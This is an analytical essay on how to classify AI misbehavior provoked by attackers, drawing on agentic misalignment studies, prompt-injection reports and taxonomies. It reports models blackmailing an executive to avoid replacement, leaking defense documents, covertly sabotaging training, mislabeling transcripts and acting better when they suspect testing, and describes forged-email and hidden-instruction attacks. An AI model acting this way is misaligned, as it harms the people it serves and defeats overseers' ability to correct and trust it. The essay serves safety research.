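# Whether AI misbehavior provoked by an attacker is misalignment, misuse or a robustness failure

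## The cases at issue and the three labels

Attacker-induced misbehavior is harmful conduct by an AI model under conditions that an adversary deliberately created. The adversary may forge an email, plant a document or arrange events for the model to find, and the model then blackmails, deceives or sabotages, sometimes even though no one told it to. The term covers inputs the model receives while in use, not tampering with its training. Researchers and security specialists disagree about what kind of failure this is. Some call it misuse because a malicious person set it up, others call it misalignment because the model chose the harmful act, and others call it a robustness failure because a hostile input broke behavior that had been good until then.

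Suppose a company has put an AI model in charge of its email. The model reads incoming messages, answers routine ones and can send mail without approval. Someone outside the company forges a note from the IT department, falsely saying that a new system will replace the model at five o'clock on the orders of a named executive. Older emails in the inbox show that this executive is having an affair. The model writes to him and threatens to tell his wife unless he cancels the replacement. The forger hoped for roughly this result, but the note contained no request for a threat.

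The story is hypothetical, but apart from the forgery it is close to a published experiment. *Agentic misalignment*, released in June 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes models that blackmailed an executive at a simulated company. In that experiment, the plan to replace the models was real within the fiction.

### Agents, and who can reach them

The email system in the story is an AI agent. NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", meaning software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. The definition is not settled, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its reply to that request. Anthropic relies instead on a common feature, which is that agents work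 out what actions to take and then take them on a user's behalf.

Such a system involves several parties. The developer trains the model, the deployer (here the company) puts it into use, and the user gives it tasks. An outsider has no authority over the system but can add to what it reads. With email this takes no skill, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Giving agents access to email is already common. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a report from the company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had done so.

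An agent's reach would matter less if it could reliably separate what it reads from what its developer and user tell it. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that current agents cannot do this because they generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the task data in a single input. An attacker can therefore write an email, file or web page that looks ordinary but contains commands. Prompt injection means placing text in material a model processes so that the model treats it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text is in outside content that the agent reads during a task. NIST calls it agent hijacking when an indirect injection leads an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

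### Five versions of the story

The forged note is one way to bring about the threat. Four variants lead to the same email, and they differ in who supplied the conditions, who chose the act and what the model believed. "Believed" is shorthand for what the model treats as true in its reasoning and actions.

| Case | What happens | Who supplied the conditions | Who chose the harmful act | What the model believed |
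|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested case | A user tells the agent to threaten the executive | The user | The user; the model complied | That its user wanted a threat sent (true) |
| Planted-instruction case | An outsider's email hides an order to threaten the executive | The outsider | The outsider; the model obeyed | That the order was one to follow (false) |
| Planted-facts case | An outsider forges news that the agent will be replaced today | The outsider | The model | That it was about to be replaced (false) |
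| False-justification case | An outsider forges a notice that the executive has agreed to receive mock threats in a security drill | The outsider | The model, mistaking what the act was | That the threat was a harmless exercise (false) |
| Natural case | The company really does plan to replace the agent today | The company, with no hostile purpose | The model | That it was about to be replaced (true) |

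Attackers already use planted instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports on research that the security company Barracuda published in October 2026. In one real-world example, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI that summarized the inbox to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details, which would nudge an employee into wiring money to the attacker. Senders hide such text in HTML comments, invisible type, encoded data or zero-width characters. It is a bit of a stretch to speak of the model's beliefs in this case. According to Anthropic, an agent has no reliable way to tell a tool's legitimate output from an instruction concealed in it, so the model may never have represented the instruction as coming from anyone in particular.

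The planted-facts case contains no instructions, so a filter that searches incoming mail for commands would let the forged note through. NIST's definition of hijacking requires malicious instructions, so it does not strictly cover this case either. The closest case in Anthropic's reply to NIST is what it calls persistent memory poisoning. An attacker puts misleading content in documents that an agent handles during routine work, and the agent saves it. The agent's later harmful action then looks like normal reasoning from information it already trusts.

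Planted facts and false justifications are easy to confuse because both deceive the model. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the model's action would be acceptable if the forged message were true. If the company really were replacing the agent at five o'clock, threatening to expose the executive's affair would still be blackmail. If the executive really had agreed to a drill, a mock threat would be fine. So the model given a false justification was wrong about what it was doing, while the model given planted facts was wrong only about whether it would be replaced and was right about the nature of its threat.

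Real messages will often mix the cases. *Agentic Email* reproduces Simon Willison's example of a note addressed to "Simon's assistant". The note claims that Simon told the sender to ask the assistant to forward his password reset emails to the sender and then delete them. It resembles a planted instruction in that it is an open request from an outsider. But the attack relies mostly on the false claim of permission, because forwarding Simon's mail would be unobjectionable if Simon had asked for it.

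The natural case and the planted-facts case can look identical to the model, down to the wording of the note. They differ in provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and who could have written it, and the model may have no access to that record. *AM-Bench* (2026) is a taxonomy and test suite for harmful agent behavior. It borrows from the fraud triangle, a model of why people commit financial fraud, and sorts cases by perceived threat, perceived opportunity and reasoning. A forged threat and a genuine one are both perceived threats, so a scheme of this sort would classify the two cases the same way despite their different provenance.

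### What the labels mean

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2025) gives definitions precise enough to test against the cases. It divides the ways AI could cause harm into four risk areas. The grouping is by structure, in particular by which actor, if any, has bad intent, so that similar countermeasures can address the harms in each area.

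Misuse occurs when the user intentionally instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. For example, a hacker might get a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, as when a model gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checking. A mistake is a harmful output, or short series of outputs, from a system that did not know it would cause harm. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. The fourth area, structural risks, covers harms from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems where no single one is at fault. It does not apply to the email case.

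Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. Their usage includes a bias that a model has absorbed in training and cannot put into words. More precisely, they ask whether the cause of the harm lies in the model and its training or in surroundings the model was not told about.

Robustness failure, which is not one of the four areas, means that a system that behaves well on ordinary inputs behaves badly on unusual or hostile ones. Its background is research on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model. According to *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), the effectiveness of such attacks has long counted as evidence that some models are brittle. NIST's hijacking tests illustrate this brittleness in an agent built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST staff planted instructions in material the agent had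 to read. The strongest attack already in circulation succeeded 11% of the time, while the best attack that NIST and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

The third label, robustness failure, describes how behavior varies with input, not anyone's intentions, so it is compatible with either of the others. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) brings in all three in one sentence, describing how adversarial prompts get around a model's alignment, for example to misuse it, by exploiting conflicts between the principles the model learned in training.

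### Where the cases fall

The requested case is misuse under any of these definitions. The user wants the harm, asks for it and goes against the developer's wishes in doing so. CS161's *Discussion 14* (2026), an exercise from a university computer security course, also classifies a fraudster's use of a model to write phishing emails as misuse, because a person is using the model as a tool.

The natural case is the standard example of misalignment. The people around the model are doing ordinary things, and the harmful plan originates with the model. Descriptions of misalignment tend to assume this. The course exercise asks students to suppose that no outside attacker is interacting with the model. NIST's announcement of its request for information associates misaligned objectives with models that may do harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The word "even" allows for misalignment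 when an attacker is present, but the reader still pictures a model acting alone.

The definitions do not fit the planted-facts case neatly. There is a malicious person, as misuse requires, but that person is not the user and has not instructed the model to do anything. Shah and colleagues are not wholly consistent about whether the malicious person must be the user. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe misuse as "a human" deliberately using the system to cause harm, and they liken their definition to an older one of "malicious use" that includes people who compromise an AI system. Under the wider wording, the forger might qualify if sending a false note to an agent counts as using it. Misalignment fits the model's behavior well enough, since the model knew it was making a threat and no developer wanted one. But the scheme sorts cases by who has bad intent, and here both the forger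 and the model seem to have it.

Calling it a mistake does not help much either. In DeepMind's sense, a mistake requires that the model not know its action will cause harm. The model did not know the notice was forged, but a blackmail threat works only because its sender understands the harm it threatens. The false-justification case comes closer, because the model did not know that its email would do harm. Even so, Shah and colleagues treat mistakes as the area without an adversary, so they expect ordinary testing and safety engineering to deal with most of them. They did not have in mind a forger who can keep rewriting the notice until it works.

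Shah and colleagues say their areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. In their mixed example, the attacker does not provoke the model. Instead, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control. Other schemes draw firmer lines. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) counts any case with malicious input as misuse. NIST's request for information lists attacks through adversarial data separately from harmful behavior by uncompromised models. The forged-note case could fit both categories, since the note is adversarial data and the model that read it was, in the usual sense, uncompromised.

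In June 2025, soon after Anthropic published its experiments, TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* pointed out that a malicious actor could manufacture a threat to an agent with privileged access and provoke it into damaging its own company. The attacker would not need access to the company's systems, because the agent already has it. Anthropic's results gave this worry some support. In a different scenario, an email from a supposed rival firm was at least sometimes enough to make the model leak confidential documents, even though the model had no specific evidence that the email was genuine.

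The label affects which fix people choose. Misuse suggests keeping hostile senders out, misalignment suggests changing how the developer trains the model, and robustness failure suggests hardening the model against hostile input. The label also affects who is held responsible for the harm, since the developer tends to get less of the blame when an account focuses on the forger than when it focuses on the model. Where safety policies and incident-reporting rules classify events by type, the label can determine which tests and duties, if any, apply to the threatening email.

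## What models did when the provoking facts were arranged

The main evidence that arranged facts can provoke a model comes from experiments Anthropic published in June 2025. Its researchers were looking for situations in which a model would do harm even though its user had asked for nothing harmful. In a single initial demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a real computer desktop and learned from a fictional company's emails that it was about to be shut down. Seven minutes before the shutdown, it sent an executive a veiled threat about his affair. Clicking through a mail program was too slow for hundreds of repetitions, so in the main study the researchers gave 16 models from several developers similar emails as plain text.

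### How the researchers set up the choice

Each model played "Alex", an agent that read all of a company's email and could send messages without approval. The researchers varied two triggers, a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals. For the threat, internal emails revealed that the company would decommission Alex later that day. For the goal conflict, the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) made serving American interests Alex's primary goal, while the emails showed the company turning toward a "global perspective". Some runs had both triggers, some had one, and a control condition had neither. To remove the threat, the researchers added emails stating clearly that Alex would stay in place whatever direction the company chose.

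The researchers put much of their work into closing off alternatives to the harmful act. The emails implied that colleagues had already argued with the executive, Kyle, and failed, so honest persuasion looked hopeless. The chief executive and the rest of the board could not be reached in time. Kyle's likely successors shared his views, so getting him fired would not help much either. The researchers wanted the models to choose between failure and one particular harmful act so that they could count that act and compare models. They also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two models, Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. They calculated each rate from 100 runs, using another Claude model and simple text matching to classify the transcripts.

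### Blackmail with two triggers and with one

The table gives the results for ten of the 16 models. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model could leak documents to a rival firm.

| Model | Blackmail, both triggers | Blackmail, replacement threat only | Leak to rival, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
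| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

With both triggers present, 12 of the 16 models blackmailed Kyle in more than half of their runs. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him on the standard prompt, but it did in 12% of runs after a small addition to the prompt.

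Removing the goal conflict cut Opus 4's blackmail rate only from 96% to 86%, but cut GPT-4.1's from 80% to about zero. In this version, the emails described the replacement as a better-performing system with exactly the same priorities, so the company's work would have continued as before. Anthropic suspected that the remaining blackmail came from a mixture of a drive for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup, but could not say how much each contributed. Some models dismissed the assurance about the new system because they could not verify it, even though they acted on the news of the shutdown, which they could not verify either.

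In the control condition, no model blackmailed anyone, and in the only harmful run, Llama 4 Maverick leaked confidential information. Compromising material in the inbox therefore did not lead to blackmail without the triggers, although Anthropic does not claim to have found every trigger.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they understood what they were doing. Grok 3 Beta described using the affair as "risky and unethical", then considered it the most effective option. Anthropic also tested a far more extreme scenario, in which Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model could cancel the emergency alert. With both triggers, seven of the ten models tested cancelled it in more than half of their runs. Anthropic called this setup extremely contrived, and excluded any model that cancelled alerts more than 1% of the time without a motive, since such a model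 might have misunderstood the situation.

### The email from a supposed rival

The leak test is the closest the study came to a planted-facts case. Alex now worked for a military contractor and had access to sensitive defense blueprints. The system prompt again told it to serve American interests, and a new executive was again changing the company's direction. This time, though, Alex read emails guaranteeing that no one would shut it down or restrict it, and making clear that leaking would not increase its influence. Someone claiming to represent a competitor that shared Alex's goal then wrote to ask for the blueprints. All 16 models sent them at least some of the time.

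The models that leaked documents relied on an unverified email. Anthropic concluded that models, like people, are susceptible to scams and phishing, and warned that avoiding threats to a model does not remove the danger from "fraudulent or misinterpreted information". The provoking facts in the blackmail scenario came from the company's own staff, but here an outsider supplied the most important fact, that a like-minded firm was ready to receive the documents, and anyone able to send an email could have made it up.

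The match is not exact, because the supposed rival asked for the documents outright, whereas in a pure planted-facts case the outsider asks for nothing harmful. In the control condition, where Alex had no conflicting goal, the models almost never complied with an outside party's request for confidential material. They complied in the main test, where the request served a goal they already had, so they were doing more than obeying a stranger. But that goal came from the deployer's instructions, and an outsider would have to find an agent with a suitable goal or guess at one.

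This is not a false-justification case either, because sending a contractor's blueprints to its competitor would have been a serious breach even if the email had been genuine. At least some models identified it as one. DeepSeek-R1 listed the violation of confidentiality among the risks but gave national security more weight. The comparison with phishing is also limited, because an employee who falls for a phishing email usually believes the action is permitted. These models had identified sending the blueprints as a breach, and any mistake they made was about whom they were helping. A closer human parallel may be a spy recruited under a false flag, who knowingly betrays an employer but is deceived about who benefits.

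Anthropic gave Opus 4 eight goals, arranged as four opposing pairs, and the model leaked in some runs under each, so the result did not depend on one patriotic goal. The rate ranged from 84% for a goal of individual autonomy to 2% for an instruction to let ethical principles guide all decisions. An attacker's chance of success would therefore depend heavily on the goal the deployer had given the agent.

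### Prohibitions and suspicion of a test

Anthropic also tested whether instructions could prevent the behavior. It added lines to the system prompt telling the model not to endanger people, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information outside the company. With both triggers present, the instructions reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its espionage rate from 96% to 75%, but a deployer still could not have relied on them. (The espionage baseline is higher than the 57% in the table because these runs included the threat of replacement.)

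In another experiment, the researchers told Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment and asked it to work out which before acting. Over 500 runs, it concluded that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and in a real deployment 21.4% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called evaluations. This may mean that ordinary tests understate the danger, because a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Anthropic was cautious about this reading, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior. The model also sorted the runs itself, so some other difference between the two groups could account for part of the gap.

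The researchers also cautioned that real work usually offers more options than their scenarios did. Their prompts placed the affair, the deadline and the executive's role close together, which may have led models to use every detail. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case of this behavior in a real deployment.

Later reruns suggest that the original percentages are imprecise. Programmers who adapted Anthropic's code for Inspect, an open-source testing framework, checked their version with ten runs per condition. Opus 4 blackmailed in 90% of runs, close to the original rate, but GPT-4.1 did so in 60%, compared with 80% originally. Without a threat, Opus 4 committed espionage in 100% of runs, compared with 57% originally. If the true rate were 57%, ten harmful runs out of ten would occur less than 1% of the time, so the gap is more likely due to a difference in setup or scoring than to chance.

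### Pressure applied through a story

Two months after Anthropic's study, *Eliciting and Analyzing Emergent Misalignment in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models* (Panpatil, Dingeto and Park, 2025) tested whether conversation alone could have a similar effect. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4 by hand until they had ten fictional scenarios in which it misbehaved. Gemini 2.5 Pro then acted out each scenario once with each of five models, adapting its lines to their replies. The five models misbehaved in 38 of the 50 conversations, or 76%. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat each misbehaved in nine of the ten scenarios, Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B in eight, and Claude Sonnet 4 in four.

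In one scenario, models lied about their past conduct to avoid deactivation because they believed a vital mission depended on them. In another, a model deliberately gave its superiors a crisis forecast that was too low, reasoning that the true figure would help cause the crisis. Both scenarios resemble the planted-facts case because no one ordered the lies. Other scenarios are closer to the requested case. In one, a user playing a relief director insisted that the model follow a flawed efficiency score, and the model then recommended allocating supplies in a way that would leave an injured person to die.

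The 76% figure is rough because Panpatil and colleagues tested each model only once on each scenario. Opus 4, the model they had used to develop all ten scenarios, resisted two of them the second time. The pressure also came from the person talking to the model, who could respond to its doubts. An outsider who can only leave a document for the model to find can't do that unless the model writes back.

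### Whether the old rates still hold

Recent Claude and GPT models no longer misbehave at the 2025 rates on the original scenarios, but some 2026 models from other developers misbehave at rates just as high as those in 2025.

The broadest comparison is in *From 8B to Frontier*, a replication posted in May 2026 that covered 22 models with 100 runs per condition. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 misbehaved in at most 1% of runs, even when the prompt stated that no human would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs and leaked documents in 97%. DeepSeek V4 Pro blackmailed in 99%, and an explicit safety instruction reduced that only to 64% but cut its leaking from 54% to 12%. The small Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed but leaked in 49% of runs, so a model that avoids one behavior may still show the other.

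Anthropic likewise reports in *Teaching Claude why* that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed on this evaluation, and it attributes the improvement to changes in training. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) saw no harmful act in 48 runs of the blackmail and espionage scenarios across four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They suspect that developers now train against these scenarios because they have been public for so long. However, they ran each scenario only six times per model, and a model that blackmailed 40% of the time would still produce six runs without blackmail about one time in 20. Publicity also cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out long after the scenarios did.

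The zeros are harder to interpret. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report Anthropic issued with the model, in which the company declined to give full results on an expanded version of the suite. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behavior there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. The run of perfect scores therefore begins with a model whose developer considered its results on closely related tests unreliable. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model voiced such suspicions significantly more than earlier ones. The July card for Claude Opus 5 reports Anthropic's best results up to then on an automated audit of behavior, but that audit covers a broad range of conduct and its score is not a blackmail rate.

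Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how the blackmail emails activated internal features of that model associated with fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed those features, misbehavior rose in some cases. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the lead author of the original study, reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of test awareness. That is far below 96%, so test awareness probably does not account for most of the improvement, but it seems to account for some.

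It may also be hard to tell whether a model has recognized a test or an attack. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a technique for putting a model's internal states into words. In runs where Claude declined to blackmail and voiced no suspicion, the technique's output included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This makes the refusals weaker evidence of how a model would respond to a real replacement notice, which would give it less reason for suspicion. In a planted-facts attack, the scenario really is constructed to manipulate the model, and a model that notices is better protected, though the protection would presumably weaken as the forgery improved.

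Recent models also misbehave in scenarios that are not yet familiar. Lynch and colleagues built simulations in which an agent had reason to object to its work. In one, a research team ordered a training run that the agent had opposed on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the run in 11 of 20 trials, and Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once. The other ten models never intervened covertly, but most of them sometimes blocked or altered the run without permission and told the team.

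A second experiment tested the effect of a single stated fact more directly. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of its answers. When the prompt said that transcripts with the opposite label would be used this way, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%. Neither version asked for a false label. The claim was in the operator's own prompt, where outsiders cannot normally write, and Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts likely to matter to Claude models in particular. A stricter definition of compliance removed most of the errors. Even so, a claim about consequences was enough to make a 2026 model from the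 family that scores zero on blackmail deliberately mislabel transcripts.

Anthropic's 2025 statement that it knew of no real cases is also out of date. Lynch and colleagues cite an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment that severe.

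### Experimenters in the attacker's place

The blackmail scenario is a natural case within its own story, but experimenters invented the executive, his affair and the deadline to see whether the model would blackmail someone. They also revised the emails to make blackmail more likely, though they never told the model to threaten anyone. An adversary would do nearly the same in a planted-facts attack, and the experiments are good evidence that such an attack could have worked on many 2025 models and could still work on some current ones.

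These results are much weaker evidence about how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The 96% for Opus 4 is the share of runs within one scenario that researchers had tuned to that model, and no one has measured how often agents in real use encounter anything similar. Lynch and colleagues give the same warning about their rates and add that a low rate may only mean that no one found a version of the scenario that leads that model to misbehave. This may apply to GPT-4.1's near-zero rate under the replacement threat alone, since Anthropic had tuned its prompts on Claude models.

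The rates do not carry over directly to attacks either. The experimenters wrote the system prompt and the entire inbox, whereas a forger usually adds a few messages to a mailbox full of real ones, at a company where the chief executive may be available to check a forged claim. But an attacker can also study one agent and keep trying. Anthropic thought its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur in the real world, which is reasonable when the facts have to come together by accident, but an attacker who can write to the agent can try to supply them deliberately.

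## The view that it is misuse

If someone forges an email and an agent responds with blackmail, the forger is the obvious person to blame, because they wanted harm and acted to cause it. Without the forged email, the agent would probably have gone on answering mail, since no model in Anthropic's experiment blackmailed anyone unprovoked. On this view, the event is an attack on a company that happened to go through its AI model, and it should be classified with other attacks.

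Security researchers often classify AI failures mainly by whether someone caused them deliberately. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) puts accidental and unintended behavior, including the effects of misaligned objectives, under safety, and deliberate exploitation under security. Its main example of exploitation is an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a model's safety filters. The distinction is useful in practice because an agent that misbehaves only in rare circumstances may still be easy to exploit if an attacker can find and create those circumstances.

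Supporters of this view also want to keep the word "misalignment" for harm that arises without an adversary. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that the word could be used to explain every failure if people infer misalignment from bad outcomes alone. The warning is about hindsight rather than attackers, but it applies to attacks too. If every successful attack counted as misalignment, a deployer told that a model is misaligned would learn little about how it behaves when no one is trying to corrupt it.

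### The definitions in *The Shadow Self*

Chen and colleagues offer a formal version of this view. They complain that other researchers use "value misalignment" inconsistently and sometimes apply it to plain misuse. In their notation, a scenario is s = (x, q, t), where x is the context or state of the environment, q is the query and t is the set of tools the agent can use. The agent is a function f that maps a scenario to an action, f(s). They apply the labels "value misalignment" and "misuse" only to actions that are not ethically acceptable.

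A scenario is malicious if any of its parts carries malicious intent, for example through a deceptive context, an adversarial query or an unsafe tool. Every other scenario is benign. An unacceptable action then gets one of three labels:

- It is misuse if the scenario is malicious or someone has deliberately compromised the agent.
- It is a malfunction if the scenario is benign and the agent is uncompromised but unreliable.
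- It is misalignment if the scenario is benign and the agent is both uncompromised and reliable.

"Reliable" here means that the agent works properly, not that its values are good.

Under these definitions, the requested case is misuse because the query is malicious. The planted-instruction, planted-facts and false-justification cases are misuse because the outsider's message makes the context malicious. The natural case has no malicious part, so the blackmail is misalignment if the agent was working properly and a malfunction if it was not, for example because it had garbled the company's emails.

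Chen and colleagues classify a case as misuse if any part of it is malicious, whatever the agent does next. Misuse therefore includes an agent that obeys a hidden order, one that falls for a fake drill and one that devises blackmail itself. Chen and colleagues wanted clear boundaries, and they get them by ignoring how the agent reached its decision once malice is present.

Other researchers use "misaligned" more broadly. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) counts an agent's compliance with instructions hidden in a web page as a "misaligned action", because the agent is no longer doing what its user wanted. But it separates such actions from harm caused by the agent's own limitations. The two schemes make much the same distinction and differ mainly in whether "misaligned" can cover both sides of it.

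### Agents in benign scenarios

Keeping the word "misalignment" for cases without an attacker would be pointless if models never did harm in such cases. Chen and colleagues therefore tested 21 agents in scenarios they intended to be entirely benign. They paired each of five motives, such as power seeking and saving effort, with each of five kinds of harmful action, and had language models write scenarios for every pair. A quality check cut the 2,500 drafts to 1,396.

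In one of their examples, patients are overwhelming a hospital and the agent that summarizes medical records has fallen behind. The harmful choice is to save time by using one of its tools to upload the records to an external service. Each of their scenarios includes at least one safe way to deal with the problem, whereas Anthropic's blackmail scenario closed off the alternatives to blackmail.

On average, the agents took the harmful action in 20.9% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 10.7%, and the small Qwen3 1.7B had the highest, 25.6%. The rate varied more by type of harm than by model. Agents disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios built around that harm and deceived someone in 37.0%, but they blackmailed in only 0.3%. The researchers also read 20 harmful runs. In 16 of them, the agent recognized the competing values but prioritized something less important,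 such as efficiency. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes similar behavior in agents that operate computers. In one case, an agent misread a slightly ambiguous but innocent request and deliberately changed a machine's security settings for remote login. The study distinguishes this from a slip such as clicking Delete instead of Save.

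Misalignment in the narrow sense is therefore common enough to study by itself. The results give less support to the claim that a model would have behaved well without the attacker. That claim looks sound for blackmail, at least in scenarios like these, but weak for data leaks, because agents leaked data in about two of every five relevant scenarios with no attacker present.

The results support the practical argument for treating attacks separately, because an attacker would imitate only the scenarios that most often lead to harmful actions. In 577 of the scenarios, none of the 21 agents took the harmful action, while the worst tenth of scenarios produced about 37% of all the harmful actions. That implies a rate of roughly 77% within that tenth, compared with an average of 20.9%.

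### When the forged and genuine emails match

Suppose two companies run the same agent on identical inboxes, and each agent receives the same note about its replacement. The IT department wrote the note at one company, and a forger wrote it at the other. The agents have the same input, so they are equally likely to send the blackmail email. If both send it, then under Chen and colleagues' definitions the first case is misalignment and the second is misuse.

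The agent's behavior can depend only on the part of a scenario that reaches the model. That part is identical in the genuine and forged scenarios, so the agent behaves the same way in both, apart from random variation between runs, yet the genuine scenario is benign and the forged one is malicious. If x meant only the text in the inbox, the two would be a single scenario, which could not be both benign and malicious. The definitions are consistent only if x also includes who wrote the note and why. "State of the environment" is broad enough to include this, but the label then depends on facts that an evaluator cannot recover from the text of the emails.

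Chen and colleagues checked the quality of their scenarios by asking a language model whether each was neutral and factual, with no explicit harmful instructions. The check did not cover where the text came from, so a forged replacement notice that reads like a routine announcement could pass. The researchers also deliberately gave each scenario facts that might lead an agent to misbehave, and the scenarios count as benign because the researchers meant no harm. If an attacker copied one of them into a real company's systems, the same text would become malicious and the same leak would become misuse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that attackers could use their templates as blueprints.

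Intent can be hard to judge even when a message contains an explicit instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) classifies instructions planted for AI systems on real web pages. Some aim to disrupt those systems or extract data, but many are defensive, such as those that protect a site's content or make AI bots reveal themselves. For one group, the researchers could tell that the text was supposed to override a model's instructions but not what the writer hoped to achieve.

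Better engineering could give an agent some information about where its input came from. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) uses the term "provenance-blind execution" for agents acting on retrieved content that has no tag for its source or trustworthiness. A verified sender address would let an agent tell a crude forgery from the genuine note. It would not help if the attacker had taken over the IT department's account, because both notes would then have the same address.

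### Labels for causes outside the model

A defender of the misuse view can accept all of this and deny that it is a problem. A fire that someone set on purpose is arson, even if an accidental fire would have burned an identical building in the same way. Investigators use other evidence to find the cause, just as they might use server logs or a confession to establish that someone forged a note. The distinction also matters because an arsonist may strike again and can pick the building that burns most easily.

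This reply successfully defends the definitions as a way of classifying events, but Chen and colleagues also make a claim about what happens inside the agent. They write that misuse typically comes from external factors, whereas misalignment comes from the agent's internal thinking, including its preferences and value patterns. When the emails match, the internal process is the same at both companies. If the agent's preferences led to blackmail where the note was genuine, they also did so where it was forged. The term "arson" avoids this difficulty because it implies nothing about the building, so a fire inspector can call a fire arson and still report that the building had no sprinklers.

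The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped write, avoids the conflict. It defines malicious use as intentionally using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm, and misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Since malicious use is something a person does, while misalignment is a tendency the model has with or without an attacker, establishing that someone forged the note would not rule out misalignment.

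### Attackers who are not users

Chen and colleagues define misuse by whether a scenario is malicious, regardless of who made it so. In many other definitions, including the main one from Shah and colleagues, misuse is something the user does. Those definitions fit the forged note badly, because the forger is not the agent's user and may not even know which model the company runs. The agent's users are the company's staff, who are among the victims.

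This difference is basic to NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's primary user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the primary user is often the victim. The taxonomy lists misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system, among the aims of direct attacks. For indirect attacks, it instead lists violations of availability, integrity and privacy. The forged note fits best under integrity, which covers making a system work against its intended objectives and toward the attacker's.

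It is less clear whether a note without instructions counts as an injection. NIST mostly describes planted prompts, though it also includes attackers who poison the documents a model consults. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) defines an indirect injection more broadly, as any content that an attacker plants in a resource an agent later reads, which would cover the forged note. Security specialists therefore have good reason to call the note an attack, but they need not call it misuse. The difference affects what a company can do. NIST's suggested responses to direct attacks include banning malicious users, but a forger who only sends email has no account to ban.

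One solution is to drop the reference to users and say that anyone who deliberately exploits an AI system misuses it. People already talk this way about other things. Someone who phones in a false report of a hostage-taking to send armed police to an enemy's house has used the police, despite having no authority over them. The comparison fits the false-justification case, but it works less well for planted facts, where the agent's response would be wrong even if the note were genuine. (The law has separate rules for harm that passes through a second wrongdoer's choice.)

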